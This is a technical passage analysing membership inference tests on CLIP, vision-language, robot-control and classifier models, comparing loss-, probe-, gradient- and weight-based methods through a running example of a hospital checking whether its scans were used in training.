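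### Pairs that a near-chance test can miss

A near-chance result on a matched split shows that a particular score, on a particular model, is hardly any higher for members than for non-members overall. Memorisation of an individual pair is a different matter. *Captured by Captions* (2025) defines it for CLIP by comparing two models:

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T) = A(f, I, T) - A(g, I, T)$$

$A$ measures how well a model aligns image $I$ with text $T$. Model $f$ is trained on the whole dataset, and model $g$ on the same dataset without this pair. A pair is memorised if leaving it out makes a large difference to how well the model aligns it.

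A membership test has access only to $f$. Suppose the hospital's scan shows a very rare tumour. A model that never trained on the scan and its report would give them a similarity of 0.12, and training on the pair raises this to 0.24. A photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog on a beach" has a similarity of 0.30 with or without training. Ranking pairs by similarity therefore puts the photograph above the scan, even though the scan is heavily memorised and the photograph is not. Thousands of pairs like the scan could be in the training data without changing the AUC much.

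The published figures rule out strong memorisation of even 1% of members. Suppose that training had made 1% of members outscore every non-member and had not changed the scores of the rest. The AUC would be 0.505, which is within Gomez's margin of error, but at an FPR of 1% the test would find about 2% of members. Cosine similarity found 1.07%. So if training did push any pairs to the very top of the ranking, they were far fewer than 1% of members.

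Other methods have found memorisation in CLIP models. Gomez cites an experiment by Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), who trained two otherwise identical models on separate sets of pairs. For each caption, they used each model to retrieve similar images from a public pool and counted how many of the objects in the original picture appeared in them. The model trained on the pair recovered more. Gomez notes that his results for whole-pair similarity do not cover small details, such as whether a model has memorised one face or one rare word.

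A near-chance result also doesn't settle whether a model could reproduce a training item. In text-only language models, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that membership tests always succeeded more often than attempts to extract the training text, and in some cases reached a score of 0.97 when nothing could be extracted. If that holds for images and captions too, a model on which membership tests fail is unlikely to reproduce an average training pair. But the experiments used data with every duplicate removed, so the finding may not apply to a scan that a journal published once and dozens of websites then copied.

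## Why does the signal fade in large-scale pretraining, and where does it remain?

Cosine similarity separates members from non-members well on a CLIP model trained on four million pairs and hardly at all on one trained on 400 million, although the two models share an architecture, a data source and a training recipe. Gomez explains this with a theorem about the similarity gap, $\Delta_N$, which is the average similarity of member pairs minus that of non-member pairs. For a model trained for $T$ epochs (passes over the data) on $N$ pairs,

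$$\Delta_N \le \frac{2\eta T L}{\tau N} = O(T/N)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast any pair's similarity can change as the weights change. $O(T/N)$ means that the upper bound on the gap grows in proportion to $T$ and shrinks in proportion to $N$. If the hospital's scan and report were among 400 million pairs rather than four million, the bound would be 100 times lower.

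### The proof

Gomez assumes that each epoch consists of one update on the whole dataset. His argument has four steps.

1. The loss on a pair changes with the pair's similarity at a rate of at most $1/\tau$ in each direction (image to text and text to image). The gradient norm for one pair is therefore at most $2L/\tau$.
2. An update averages $N$ gradients and multiplies the result by $\eta$, so one pair moves the weights by at most $2\eta L/(\tau N)$ per epoch.
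3. Over $T$ epochs, that adds up to at most $2\eta T L/(\tau N)$.
4. Moving the weights by some distance changes a pair's similarity by at most $L$ times that distance. A non-member's expected similarity stays the same, so the change in the member's similarity is the gap.

Step 4 multiplies by $L$ a second time, so the bound should contain $L^2$. This doesn't change how the bound depends on $N$. More seriously, Gomez treats the distance in step 3 as the total change in the weights during training, but it is only the change from one pair. All $N$ pairs together can move the weights $N$ times as far. Training also changes a non-member's similarity, because a useful CLIP model must learn to match new images with new captions.

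We can repair the argument by comparing two training runs that differ only in whether the data includes the hospital's pair. The membership signal is then the difference between the pair's similarities in the two runs, and it depends on how far apart the two sets of weights end up. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analyses how this distance changes during training. Once the weights differ, the gradients of every other pair differ too, so one pair's influence can compound through later steps. If $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, each step can multiply the existing distance by up to $1 + \eta\beta$. With small steps, the distance doesn't grow by itself if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and it shrinks if the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere), but neural networks have neither kind of loss.

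With one update per epoch, compounding makes the bound larger, but the bound still scales as $1/N$. If $\eta\beta$ were 0.1, the bound after 32 epochs would be about six times what simple addition gives, for any $N$.

Mini-batches are a bigger problem for Gomez's argument. He trained all three of his models with batches of 8,192 pairs and the same learning rate. A mini-batch update divides by the batch size $B$, so each pair pushes the weights by up to $2\eta L/(\tau B)$ per epoch, which doesn't depend on $N$. An epoch of mini-batches is equivalent in expectation to one full-batch update, as he argues, only if the full-batch update uses a learning rate $N/B$ times as high, which cancels the $N$ in the denominator. The bound that Hardt and colleagues prove for convex losses also doesn't shrink with $N$ at a fixed number of epochs. It divides by the number of training examples but sums the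 learning rate over all steps, and the number of steps grows with the number of examples.

So the theorem does not cover the models Gomez trained. Forgetting could still produce a $1/N$ rate. Suppose that each step on other data erases 0.1% of whatever difference the hospital's pair has made. An epoch takes about 490 steps with four million pairs, 4,900 with 40 million and 49,000 with 400 million. Averaged over pairs, the difference left at the end of training would be about 2.0, 0.20 and 0.020 times the difference made by one step on the pair, falling tenfold each time $N$ grows tenfold. The number of epochs would hardly matter, because the effect of early passes would have worn off. Gomez kept $T$ at 32 throughout, so his experiment tests only the dependence on $N$.

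He also states that the bound does not apply to tests based on gradients. But a pair that barely changes the weights also barely changes any smooth function of them, including the gradient. A gradient test may have a more favourable constant, but nothing in the argument suggests that it would avoid the decline.

### Testing the rate on three models

Gomez measured the AUC of cosine similarity on models trained on 4, 40 and 400 million pairs, using the same matched members and non-members. The smallest model's AUC was 0.941, not 0.872 as stated in the discussion of overlap above. The table converts each AUC to $d$, the gap between members and non-members in standard deviations, and compares it with the value that a tenfold change from the middle model would give.

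| Training pairs | AUC | $d$ | $d$ if the gap changes tenfold | Resulting AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.941 | 2.21 | 4.51 | 0.999 |
| 40 million | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| 400 million | 0.511 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.513 |

From 40 to 400 million pairs, $d$ falls by a factor of about 11.5. Sampling error alone could produce any factor from 8 to 21, so this fits the prediction. From 4 to 40 million pairs, $d$ falls by a factor of only 4.9, and with 27,000 pairs on each side, sampling error can't explain the shortfall.

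Gomez reports a better fit. He plotted the gap in similarity, without dividing it by the standard deviation, against $1/N$ on logarithmic axes and found a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be exact proportionality. Both results can be right if similarities vary about 1.7 times as much from pair to pair in the smallest model as in the largest. But he also writes that a curve using the 40-million model's standard deviation passes through all three AUCs. By his formula, that curve should give an AUC of about 0.999 for the smallest model, well above the 0.941 he measured.

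Three models are enough to show that the signal collapses with scale, but not to determine the exact relationship. If the $1/N$ rate continued to 2.3 billion pairs, the size of some public datasets, $d$ would be about 0.007 and the AUC 0.502.

### Calibrated tests lose less

The collapse is specific to a test that applies one threshold to all pairs. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied tests that calibrate for each item by training shadow models with and without it. They found that the advantage over guessing follows a power law in $S$, the number of training examples per class:

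$$\log(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = -\beta_S \log S - \beta_0$$

In their simplified model, $\beta_S$ is one half, so 100 times as much data reduces the advantage by a factor of 10. The model is a classifier that averages the $S$ training vectors in each class and scores an item by its inner product with that average. Adding an item to the training set changes its score by an amount proportional to $1/S$. A calibrated test has to detect this change against the random variation between training sets, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{S}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$.

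When an attack applies a single threshold to CLIP similarity, the noise is the natural variation in similarity between image-text pairs. This variation stays about the same however much data the developers use, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls as fast as the signal does.

Tobaben and colleagues confirmed the power law on image classifiers that they fine-tuned from pretrained networks. Nobody has tested it on CLIP's pretraining, where training shadow models would take too much compute. The power law still suggests that part of the signal remains after large-scale training, hidden by the variation between pairs.

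### Is the information inside the model but missing from its output?

A generative model converts thousands of numbers per token into a few words, so its hidden states (the vectors each layer passes to the next) could contain a trace of training that doesn't affect the output. Zhu and colleagues looked for such a trace with probes, small classifiers trained to predict membership from hidden states. They asked four models to describe images from the COCO split and recorded the final-layer vectors of the vision encoder and the language model. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the averages of these vectors over tokens. A third probe learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

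For LLaVA-1.5, Cambrian-1 and Molmo, the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.56. For LLaVA-OneVision, they reached 0.65. Probing other layers, generating longer descriptions and using versions of LLaVA-OneVision with up to 72 billion parameters made little difference. On the chart and document sets, most results were again close to chance. The main exception was the imperfectly matched InfoVQA, where the AUC reached about 0.73.

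These results rule out an obvious membership signal, but a faint one could have gone undetected. Zhu and colleagues had only 600 images per dataset, and a probe with thousands of weights mostly fits noise when trained on a few hundred examples.

They also tried to estimate the best result any probe could achieve. The Bayes error rate is the share of mistakes made by a perfect classifier, one that knows the true probability of membership for every hidden state $h$:

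$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\,1 - \max\{P(\text{member} \mid h),\; P(\text{non-member} \mid h)\}\,\big]$$

On a balanced set, this error is half the overlap coefficient of the two distributions, so it is 50% if the distributions are identical. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Zhu and colleagues approximated the error from distances between image vectors. They linked nearby images into regions of confident labels, spread those labels to the remaining images and counted the mistakes. Most of their estimates were between 20% and 30%, so they concluded that the best possible accuracy is around 70%.

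Zhu and colleagues' own control undermines the 70% figure. They repeated the calculation with vectors from EfficientNet, which had not been trained on any of these images. Since the COCO split is random, the true error there should be 50%, but the estimate was 22.3%. The estimate for LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder was higher, at 33.8%, even though EfficientNet has no membership information. The method clearly underestimates the error on samples this small. Zhu and colleagues call it highly optimistic, and their pessimism about single images may be justified, but they have not shown that 70% is the ceiling.

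### Probes with better results

In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) reported much stronger signals in LLaVA-OneVision. They averaged each layer's activations over all tokens, trained a probe on each layer and reported the best probe's AUC. Members came from the training portions of seven public datasets and non-members from the test portions, with 1,000 of each per dataset. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

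| Dataset | Language-model activations | Vision-encoder activations |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.990 | 0.802 |
| IconQA | 0.903 | 0.828 |
| A-OKVQA | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| ChartQA | 0.682 | 0.691 |
| MathV360K | 0.660 | 0.629 |
| TextCaps | 0.601 | 0.618 |
| Magpie (text only) | 0.552 | 0.520 |
| All seven mixed | 0.634 | 0.673 |

An AUC of 0.99 for a model trained on this much data is suspicious. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues compared the image sets by their averages on two measures, a hash of the greyscale image and a structural similarity index. They found no significant differences and concluded that the nature of the task explains the results. But two sets can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart, and neither measure covers the text. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also ran no model-free baseline on these datasets. On ChartQA, Zhu and colleagues got 0.577 from the images alone,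 so some of the 0.69 is probably unrelated to training.

The Magpie row is an accidental control, because Magpie has no images and the researchers paired every text with the same black picture. The vision encoder's activations should then be identical for members and non-members, yet the best layer still scored 0.52. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results may explain that small excess, but not the scores on ScienceQA and IconQA. Their results on text-only models also call for caution. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date, the probes scored 0.99, but simple rules that never query the model had already scored 0.987.

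Newer work on text models uses better controls. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared their probes with a model-free text classifier and retrained them on shuffled labels. For Tulu 3, an open language model with published post-training data, the highest AUCs were 0.553 and 0.605 on two datasets. For the Qwen2 model and a harder version of WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.78, well above the baseline. Those members and non-members still differ in date, though, and a language model's activations may encode the period of a text better than word counts do. The two lower figures are therefore the safer guide to what activations reveal about membership. (*AttenMIA* (2026) applies the same idea to attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others.)

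Dai and colleagues then distinguished the information in a model's layers from the information the model uses to predict text. At each layer, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the next token of the correct text from that layer's vectors, and how well the model's own output layer could do so from the same vectors. They compared these scores before and after further training, for members and non-members. Ordinary fine-tuning improved both scores more for members, and the difference grew with the number of epochs.

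They got a different result when they used reinforcement learning to push a model into reconstructing a suspected training text. This extra training made the output layer worse at predicting the correct text, but less so for members. The difference at the final layer was about 0.2 nats per token, equivalent to a probability about 20% higher. There was no comparable difference in the information available to the probe. So a tester who can retrain a text model may expose traces that don't appear in its normal output. It is unknown whether this works for image-text pairs from pretraining.

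### Three obstacles and three easier cases

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why single images are so hard to test, and for each they describe a situation where testing is easier.

The signal fades partly because many newer models see each example only once, and later training can erase the effect of earlier examples. The first LLaVA, by contrast, trained for several epochs. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can strengthen the signal. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for 10 epochs on chart and document images using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The AUC for perplexity, calculated on text the model generated, rose to 0.608 for charts (ChartQA) and 0.652 for documents (DocVQA). The ChartQA figure is not far above the 0.577 that the image-only classifier had reached on the same dataset.

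Models that control robots are a much clearer example. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement, and developers often fine-tune it for many epochs on a small set of demonstrations. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on half of the demonstrations in each of four datasets and kept the other half as non-members. On single steps of a demonstration, a likelihood test had an average AUC of 0.81 for OpenVLA and 0.9998 for $\pi_0$-fast, where it found 95% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. If someone fine-tuned a small medical model for many epochs on the hospital's archive, the hospital would have a far better chance of detecting it than with CLIP.

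**Rewritten captions.** A tester who doesn't have the training text has to use the model's own description of the image, which drifts further from the training text with each token. To measure how much this weakens the test, Zhu and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision describe all the images, then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the descriptions of the member images. After three epochs, tests on LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions were still close to chance, but perplexity on the LLaVA-OneVision descriptions already had an AUC of almost 0.8.

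| Perplexity test | ChartQA: AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | DocVQA: AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs, model's own text | 0.608 | 16% | 0.652 | 19% |
| 3 epochs, true text | 0.782 | 8% | 0.753 | 19% |

Having the true text improves the ranking overall but not necessarily the most confident guesses. At an FPR of 5%, the attack finds 8% of members. If the scores of members and non-members followed normal curves of equal spread, its AUC of 0.782 would correspond to finding 29%. Some non-members presumably have descriptions so predictable that they rank above most members. How much having the report helps the hospital depends on whether the developers trained on its original wording.

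Image quality, noise and the number of objects affect a model's confidence far more than membership does. Zhu and colleagues therefore followed Hu and colleagues in averaging scores over sets of images, testing sets of 1 to 100 on LLaVA-OneVision. Members and non-members became much easier to tell apart as the sets grew, even with tests that were barely better than chance on one image.

However, the way these sets were formed exaggerates the improvement. All 1,000 were drawn, with replacement, from the same pools of 300 members and 300 non-members. Even if a test is useless, the members may score slightly higher on average by chance, and a typical difference is $\sqrt{2/300}$, or 0.08 standard deviations. This difference carries over to the sets. Averages of 100 images vary only a tenth as much as single scores, so the difference becomes 0.8 standard deviations and the AUC rises to about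 0.72. Ruling this out would require fresh images for each set.

### How many pairs would a collection need?

On the 400-million-pair model, Gomez's loss-and-gradient test had an AUC of 0.534, or a gap of $d = 0.121$. If the hospital averages the scores of $n$ pairs, the gap grows to $0.121\sqrt{n}$, by the same square-root rule as for Hu and colleagues' sets. An AUC of 0.95 requires a gap of 2.326, so

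$$n = \left(\frac{2.326}{0.121}\right)^2 \approx 370$$

At that point the test would identify half of all member collections at an FPR of 1%. With cosine similarity, whose AUC was 0.511, the hospital would need more than 3,500 pairs.

The calculation assumes that the developers trained on either all of the pairs or none of them. If they had trained on only half, the gap would be half as large and the hospital would need four times as many pairs, or about 1,500.

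It also assumes that the scores are independent, which is rarely true of a real collection. The hospital's scans may come from two machines, its reports from five radiologists who reuse the same phrases, and many of its pairs from the same patients. If these features raise one pair's score, they raise the others' too. With an average correlation of $\rho$ between scores in a collection, $n$ pairs are worth only

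$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of just 0.01, the 370 pairs are worth 79, and the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.78. More pairs would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho = 100$, which limits the AUC to 0.80.

The robot experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest how strong such correlations can be. For $\pi_0$-fast, a test based on the error in the predicted movement had an average AUC of 0.9731 on single steps. Averaging the score over every step of a demonstration raised the AUC only to 0.9733. If the steps had been independent, averaging even a few of them would have brought it close to 1.

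The hospital can reduce this problem if it has other pairs from the same machines, radiologists and years that it knows nobody trained on. When it compares the suspected pairs with these, the features they share largely cancel out. Those features would still affect a comparison with another hospital's archive.

### Repeated and rare pairs

Pairs that occur many times may remain detectable even in a large dataset. LLaVA-OneVision had the clearest trace of COCO in its hidden states, even though it trained on those images during alignment and later training should have weakened the effects of that stage. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the trace persisted because photographs were repeated in the model's training data. The evidence from text models is mixed. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data weakened their probes on benchmarks that separate members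 from non-members by date, but made no significant difference on the others.

If 100 copies of a pair had the same effect as 100 times as many epochs, then under the $T/N$ rate its gap would match that of an ordinary pair in a dataset 100 times smaller. Such pairs would be as easy to detect in the 400-million-pair model as ordinary members are in the four-million-pair model, with an AUC of about 0.94. This estimate is rough, because the dependence on $T$ is untested and websites that copy an image often change its caption.

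Such pairs could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark. If 27 of Gomez's 27,000 members each had 100 copies in the training data, they would raise the overall AUC by about 0.0004, a small fraction of its standard error. A widely copied scan might therefore be detectable on a model whose published AUC is close to 0.5.

Rare pairs can stand out without being repeated. In the simplified model of Tobaben and colleagues, an item is more exposed the further it lies from the average of its class, and exposure depends on the number of examples in that class, $S$, rather than the size of the whole dataset. CLIP has no classes, but a similar principle may apply. A collection of 400 million pairs might include only 20 scans of a particular tumour, which would leave few other examples to dilute the effect of the hospital's. In their experiments, the attacker's advantage on the most vulnerable item fell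 more slowly as $S$ grew than the average advantage did. Extrapolating from this, they estimate that protecting the most exposed items through dataset size alone would take an extremely large number of examples per class.

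## Why might gradients and weights reveal more than the loss?

The loss reduces a model's response to an image-text pair to one number. A tester with white-box access can also examine the gradient and the weights, which may hold traces of a training pair that don't show up in the loss.

A short gradient is weak evidence of membership on its own. Training is usually expected to push the gradient on each member towards zero, but an easy pair has a short gradient whether or not the model was trained on it. Gradient length therefore has the same main weakness as the loss.

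A gradient's direction can provide information that the loss does not. In the earlier example of one weight and two training items, the gradients settled at 2 and −2, so they cancelled out. In a large model that has settled, each member's gradient likewise cancels the sum of the other members' gradients, while a non-member's gradient has no such counterpart.

The weights themselves are a running total of past updates. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and batches $B_1, B_2, \dots$, the training steps add up to

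$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{start}} - \eta\sum_{k}\sum_{(x,t)\in B_k}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_k; x, t)$$

If the developers trained on the hospital's pair, its gradients are part of that sum. Finding them is hard because the hospital can't recalculate them without the earlier weights $\theta_k$.

### The gradient of the contrastive loss

For contrastive models, one kind of gradient needs no weights at all. Let $u$ be the image's vector, $v_1$ the vector of the right caption, and $v_2, \dots, v_n$ the vectors of the other captions in the batch. With $s_j = u \cdot v_j$, the image-to-text half of the InfoNCE loss is

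$$L = -\frac{s_1}{\tau} + \log\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$$

The gradient of $s_j$ with respect to $u$ is $v_j$. The first term therefore contributes $-v_1/\tau$. The second contributes each $v_j/\tau$ multiplied by $p_j$, the probability that the model gives to caption $j$. Together,

$$\nabla_u L = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j v_j - v_1\Big)$$

The gradient is the average of the caption embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the embedding of the right caption. If the model is certain of the right caption, the two are equal and the gradient is zero.

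Suppose the hospital's scan has a similarity of 0.30 with its own report and 0.20 and 0.10 with two other reports, and the temperature is 0.07.

| Report | Similarity | Probability | Coefficient of its vector in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.77 | −3.27 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.64 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. The gradient norm also depends on how similar the reports are to one another. It is 4.25 if their vectors are perpendicular and 1.90 if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, with the same loss. So the norm contains information that the loss lacks, but here that information concerns the other reports in the batch, which the hospital chose. The loss also limits the norm, which can be at most $2(1-p_1)/\tau$, or 6.5 in this example.

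The formula uses only the vectors and the temperature. A tester with black-box access to the vectors can calculate this gradient, and Gomez's loss-and-gradient test uses a gradient of this kind. The gradient summarizes the same vectors as the cosine similarity, but in a different way.

A gradient with respect to the weights contains information about the activations as well as the loss. Suppose the encoder's last layer multiplies a list of activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce $u$, without scaling the result to length one. Let $g = \nabla_u L$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then the table of products $g h^\top$, whose norm is $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$. If two scans had the same $g$, of length 4.25, but activations of lengths 10 and 20, their gradients would have norms of 42.5 and 85. Gradients for earlier layers also involve the weights in between, so calculating them requires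 white-box access. However, activations depend heavily on what an image shows, so a gradient with more numbers is not necessarily better evidence of membership.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible test needs only the loss. Such a test compares two probabilities, that of obtaining these exact weights by training with the item and that of obtaining them by training without it. To calculate them, Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that training is random and produces weights $\theta$ with probability

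$$P(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i)\Big)$$

where $R$ sets how random training is. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. It makes weights with a low total loss more likely, and gives any two sets of weights with the same total loss the same probability.

The rest follows quickly. Adding an item $z$ to the training data multiplies the expression by $e^{-\ell(\theta; z)/R}$ and changes the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every other factor cancels when the tester divides one probability by the other, which leaves

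$$\log\frac{P(\theta \mid \text{with } z)}{P(\theta \mid \text{without } z)} = \frac{\ell_{\text{typical}}(z) - \ell(\theta; z)}{R}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{typical}}(z)$ is the loss that models trained without the item typically have on it. The weights matter only through the loss, so white-box access adds nothing beyond the loss itself.

For example, let $R = 0.1$ and suppose the hospital starts at even odds. If its pair has a loss of 0.26 and models that never trained on the pair typically have a loss of 0.40 on it, the log ratio is 1.4 and the probability of membership is 80%. If the typical loss is also 0.26, the probability stays at 50%. Each pair therefore needs its own loss threshold, and finding it normally means training shadow models.

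Sablayrolles and colleagues also built a test that uses the direction of the gradient. It trains a second model on separate data and checks whether the difference between the two models' weights points in the direction that a training step on the item would have moved them. On a simple classifier of trucks and boats, with 400 images in the experiment, the test was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. The higher accuracy does not contradict their theorem, because the direction score is, to a first approximation, the second model's loss on the item minus the target's loss. The test is therefore a loss test with a separate threshold for each item. They could not apply it to neural networks, because two networks that behave identically can have their internal units in a different order, so their weights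 can't be compared directly.

The argument also fits CLIP poorly, regardless of how random training is, because the cancellation requires a total loss with a separate term for each item. In a contrastive loss, the hospital's report also serves as a wrong answer for other scans in its batch. Removing the pair would therefore change those scans' losses too, so the pair's own loss would not capture the full effect of its removal.

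### The reply from stochastic gradient descent

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, rejected the assumption that trained weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size on random batches, so the weights keep fluctuating near a minimum of the loss. Suri and colleagues used recent theory to derive the distribution of these fluctuations.

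If a minimum lies at the bottom of a valley that curves 100 times more strongly across than along, the Boltzmann assumption implies that the final weights scatter ten times as widely along the valley as across it. In stochastic gradient descent, however, the randomness from the batches is stronger in the steep direction, and with a small learning rate the analysis gives about the same scatter in both directions. Two sets of weights with the same training loss can then have different probabilities, so the cancellation fails. The dispute is about whether the Boltzmann assumption correctly describes how training distributes the final weights.

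If scatter is equal in all directions, what matters is how far the final weights are from the minimum. The tester should therefore compare their distance from $\theta_{\text{with}}$, the minimum when the training data includes the item, with their distance from $\theta_{\text{without}}$, the minimum when it doesn't. Suri and colleagues turned this into a score. Without the terms for weight decay, which hardly affected the results, it is

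$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell(\theta; z)}{1+\mu} - \frac{n}{\eta}\Big(\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{with}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{without}}\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum, which controls how much of the previous step carries over into the next. (The loss has a plus sign, which looks backwards, but they show that the whole score can be rewritten to fall as the loss rises.)

The tester doesn't know where either minimum is, but can estimate it from the gradient and the Hessian $H$, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. In one dimension, the loss $(w-3)^2$ has a gradient of 4 and a curvature of 2 at $w = 5$, so the distance to the minimum is 4/2 = 2. With many weights, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives an estimate of the distance and direction to the minimum, which is why the test is called the Inverse Hessian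 Attack.

They tested it on small models, training each on a random half of a dataset and using the other half as non-members, a matched split. LiRA, the shadow-model test of Carlini and colleagues, compares an item's loss with its losses on models trained with and without it. Self-influence, a test by Cohen and Giryes (2024), uses the inverse Hessian and the item's own gradient but not other items' gradients.

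| Test | Shopping records: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Odd or even digits: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Clothing images: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.531 | 0.97% | 0.500 | 0.97% | 0.507 | 1.0% |
| Self-influence | 0.531 | 0.97% | 0.500 | 0.97% | 0.507 | 0.98% |
| LiRA | 0.644 | 4.7% | 0.568 | 2.8% | 0.578 | 3.0% |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.703 | 13.7% | 0.542 | 2.6% | 0.594 | 4.1% |

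In the self-influence row, curvature and the item's own gradient gave no improvement over the loss. An experiment on a smaller set of shopping records gave a similar result. The size of the item's influence on the weights had an AUC of 0.591 and found 1.0% of members at an FPR of 1%. The alignment between the item's influence and that of all the other training items reached 0.704 and 2.6%. The two together reached 0.779 and 17.6%, and adding the loss raised this only to 0.791 and 20%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the direction of the influence, while its size corrects for items that would move the weights a lot in any case.

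To measure that alignment, the tester must have every other training item. Suri and colleagues write that the test performs far worse without them. The hospital would need the other 400 million pairs, and anyone with those would probably have the full list and could look up the scan. The test is designed for developers who already know what they trained on and want to measure how much a model leaks.

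The advantage of Suri and colleagues' test could have come from the weights or from knowing all the other items. They compared it with a loss-based test that had the same knowledge and trained 100 shadow models per item. That test had an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for theirs. But LiRA, which is also loss-based, had an AUC of only 0.633 with this knowledge and 0.767 without it. Extra information can't hurt a test that makes the best use of it, so neither loss-based test was the best possible. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much the weights add, and the paper leaves that question open.

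The Hessian's size is another obstacle. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so it would take up about 40 petabytes for a model with 100 million weights. An approximation that never stores the matrix worked just as well in their experiments, but took 85 seconds per item on a network with only 32 hidden units.

Neither side's theory covers CLIP's training. The analysis of stochastic gradient descent assumes a fixed learning rate and weights that have settled near a minimum, but CLIP's developers used a different optimiser, Adam, and lowered the learning rate throughout training. The analysis also assumes that removing one item leaves the curvature and the lowest achievable loss unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold unless the item is an outlier, and a scan of a very rare tumour is an outlier.

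### Weights as a substitute for shadow models

Even if the loss is enough in principle, the weights may help a tester interpret it. Dorseuil and colleagues worked out by how much training on one item lowers its loss in linear regression. For $n$ training items and $p$ weights, the expected reduction is approximately

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon^2\,h}{n-p}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that even the true model would make on the item, and the item's leverage $h$ measures how far its features are from the average. With $n - p = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, raising the leverage from 5 to 50 raises the expected reduction from 0.01 to 0.1. The most exposed items are therefore both unusual and hard to predict.

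For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues calculate a similar score from the last layer of a single trained model. They report that it identifies the items most vulnerable to shadow-model tests better than the loss or the gradient norm does. The score estimates how exposed an item would be if it were a member, not whether it is one. The hospital could still use it to choose which scans are worth testing, without training shadow models.

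### Rebuilding the weights of an image classifier

Researchers had tried white-box tests on classifiers well before the inverse-Hessian work. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019) trained a classifier to recognise members from a model's activations and gradients. Suri and colleagues describe the results as not significantly better than those of a loss-based test, whereas *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) credits the paper with significant gains in accuracy. According to *ImpMIA*, Leino and Fredrikson (2020) found that gradient norms alone were a strong signal and that a classifier trained on gradients did better still. *ImpMIA* reports that neither test could be rerun because the code was unavailable.

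*ImpMIA* itself treats the weights as a sum of gradients. It relies on a theorem about certain networks that continue training after they classify every training item correctly. Apart from their overall scale, the weights of such a network approach

$$\theta = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{members}} \lambda_i\, g_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of item $i$'s margin, meaning the score for the right class minus the highest score for any other class. All these gradients are taken at the final weights, which avoids the problem that the hospital can't see the earlier ones.

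The tester calculates the gradient $g_i$ for each candidate and solves for the coefficients that best rebuild the weights from these gradients. Suppose a model has the weights (4, 3, 1) and three candidates have the gradients (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Only the coefficients 2, 1 and 0 rebuild the weights, so the third candidate looks like a non-member. In theory, members far from the boundary between classes also have a coefficient of zero, so the test misses them.

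The main experiments used image classifiers trained on 25,000 images for 400 epochs. In the main setting, the pool also held 55,000 non-members, 50,000 of them from other image collections, so members and non-members were not matched. The table gives the paper's TPR at an FPR of 0.01% on CINIC-10, a set of small labelled images, and shows how much the results depend on the setting.

| Setting | LiRA | ImpMIA |
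|---|---|---|
| One source, training settings known | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| One source, training settings wrong | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Most non-members from other sources | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| Share of members unknown | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three difficulties at once | 2.27% | 5.32% |

On the matched split, the loss-based test finds about twice as many members as *ImpMIA*, and it still finds more when the tester faces any one of the difficulties. *ImpMIA* finds more at this FPR only when the difficulties are combined. Its main advantage is that it needs no shadow models, which matters for models too expensive to retrain.

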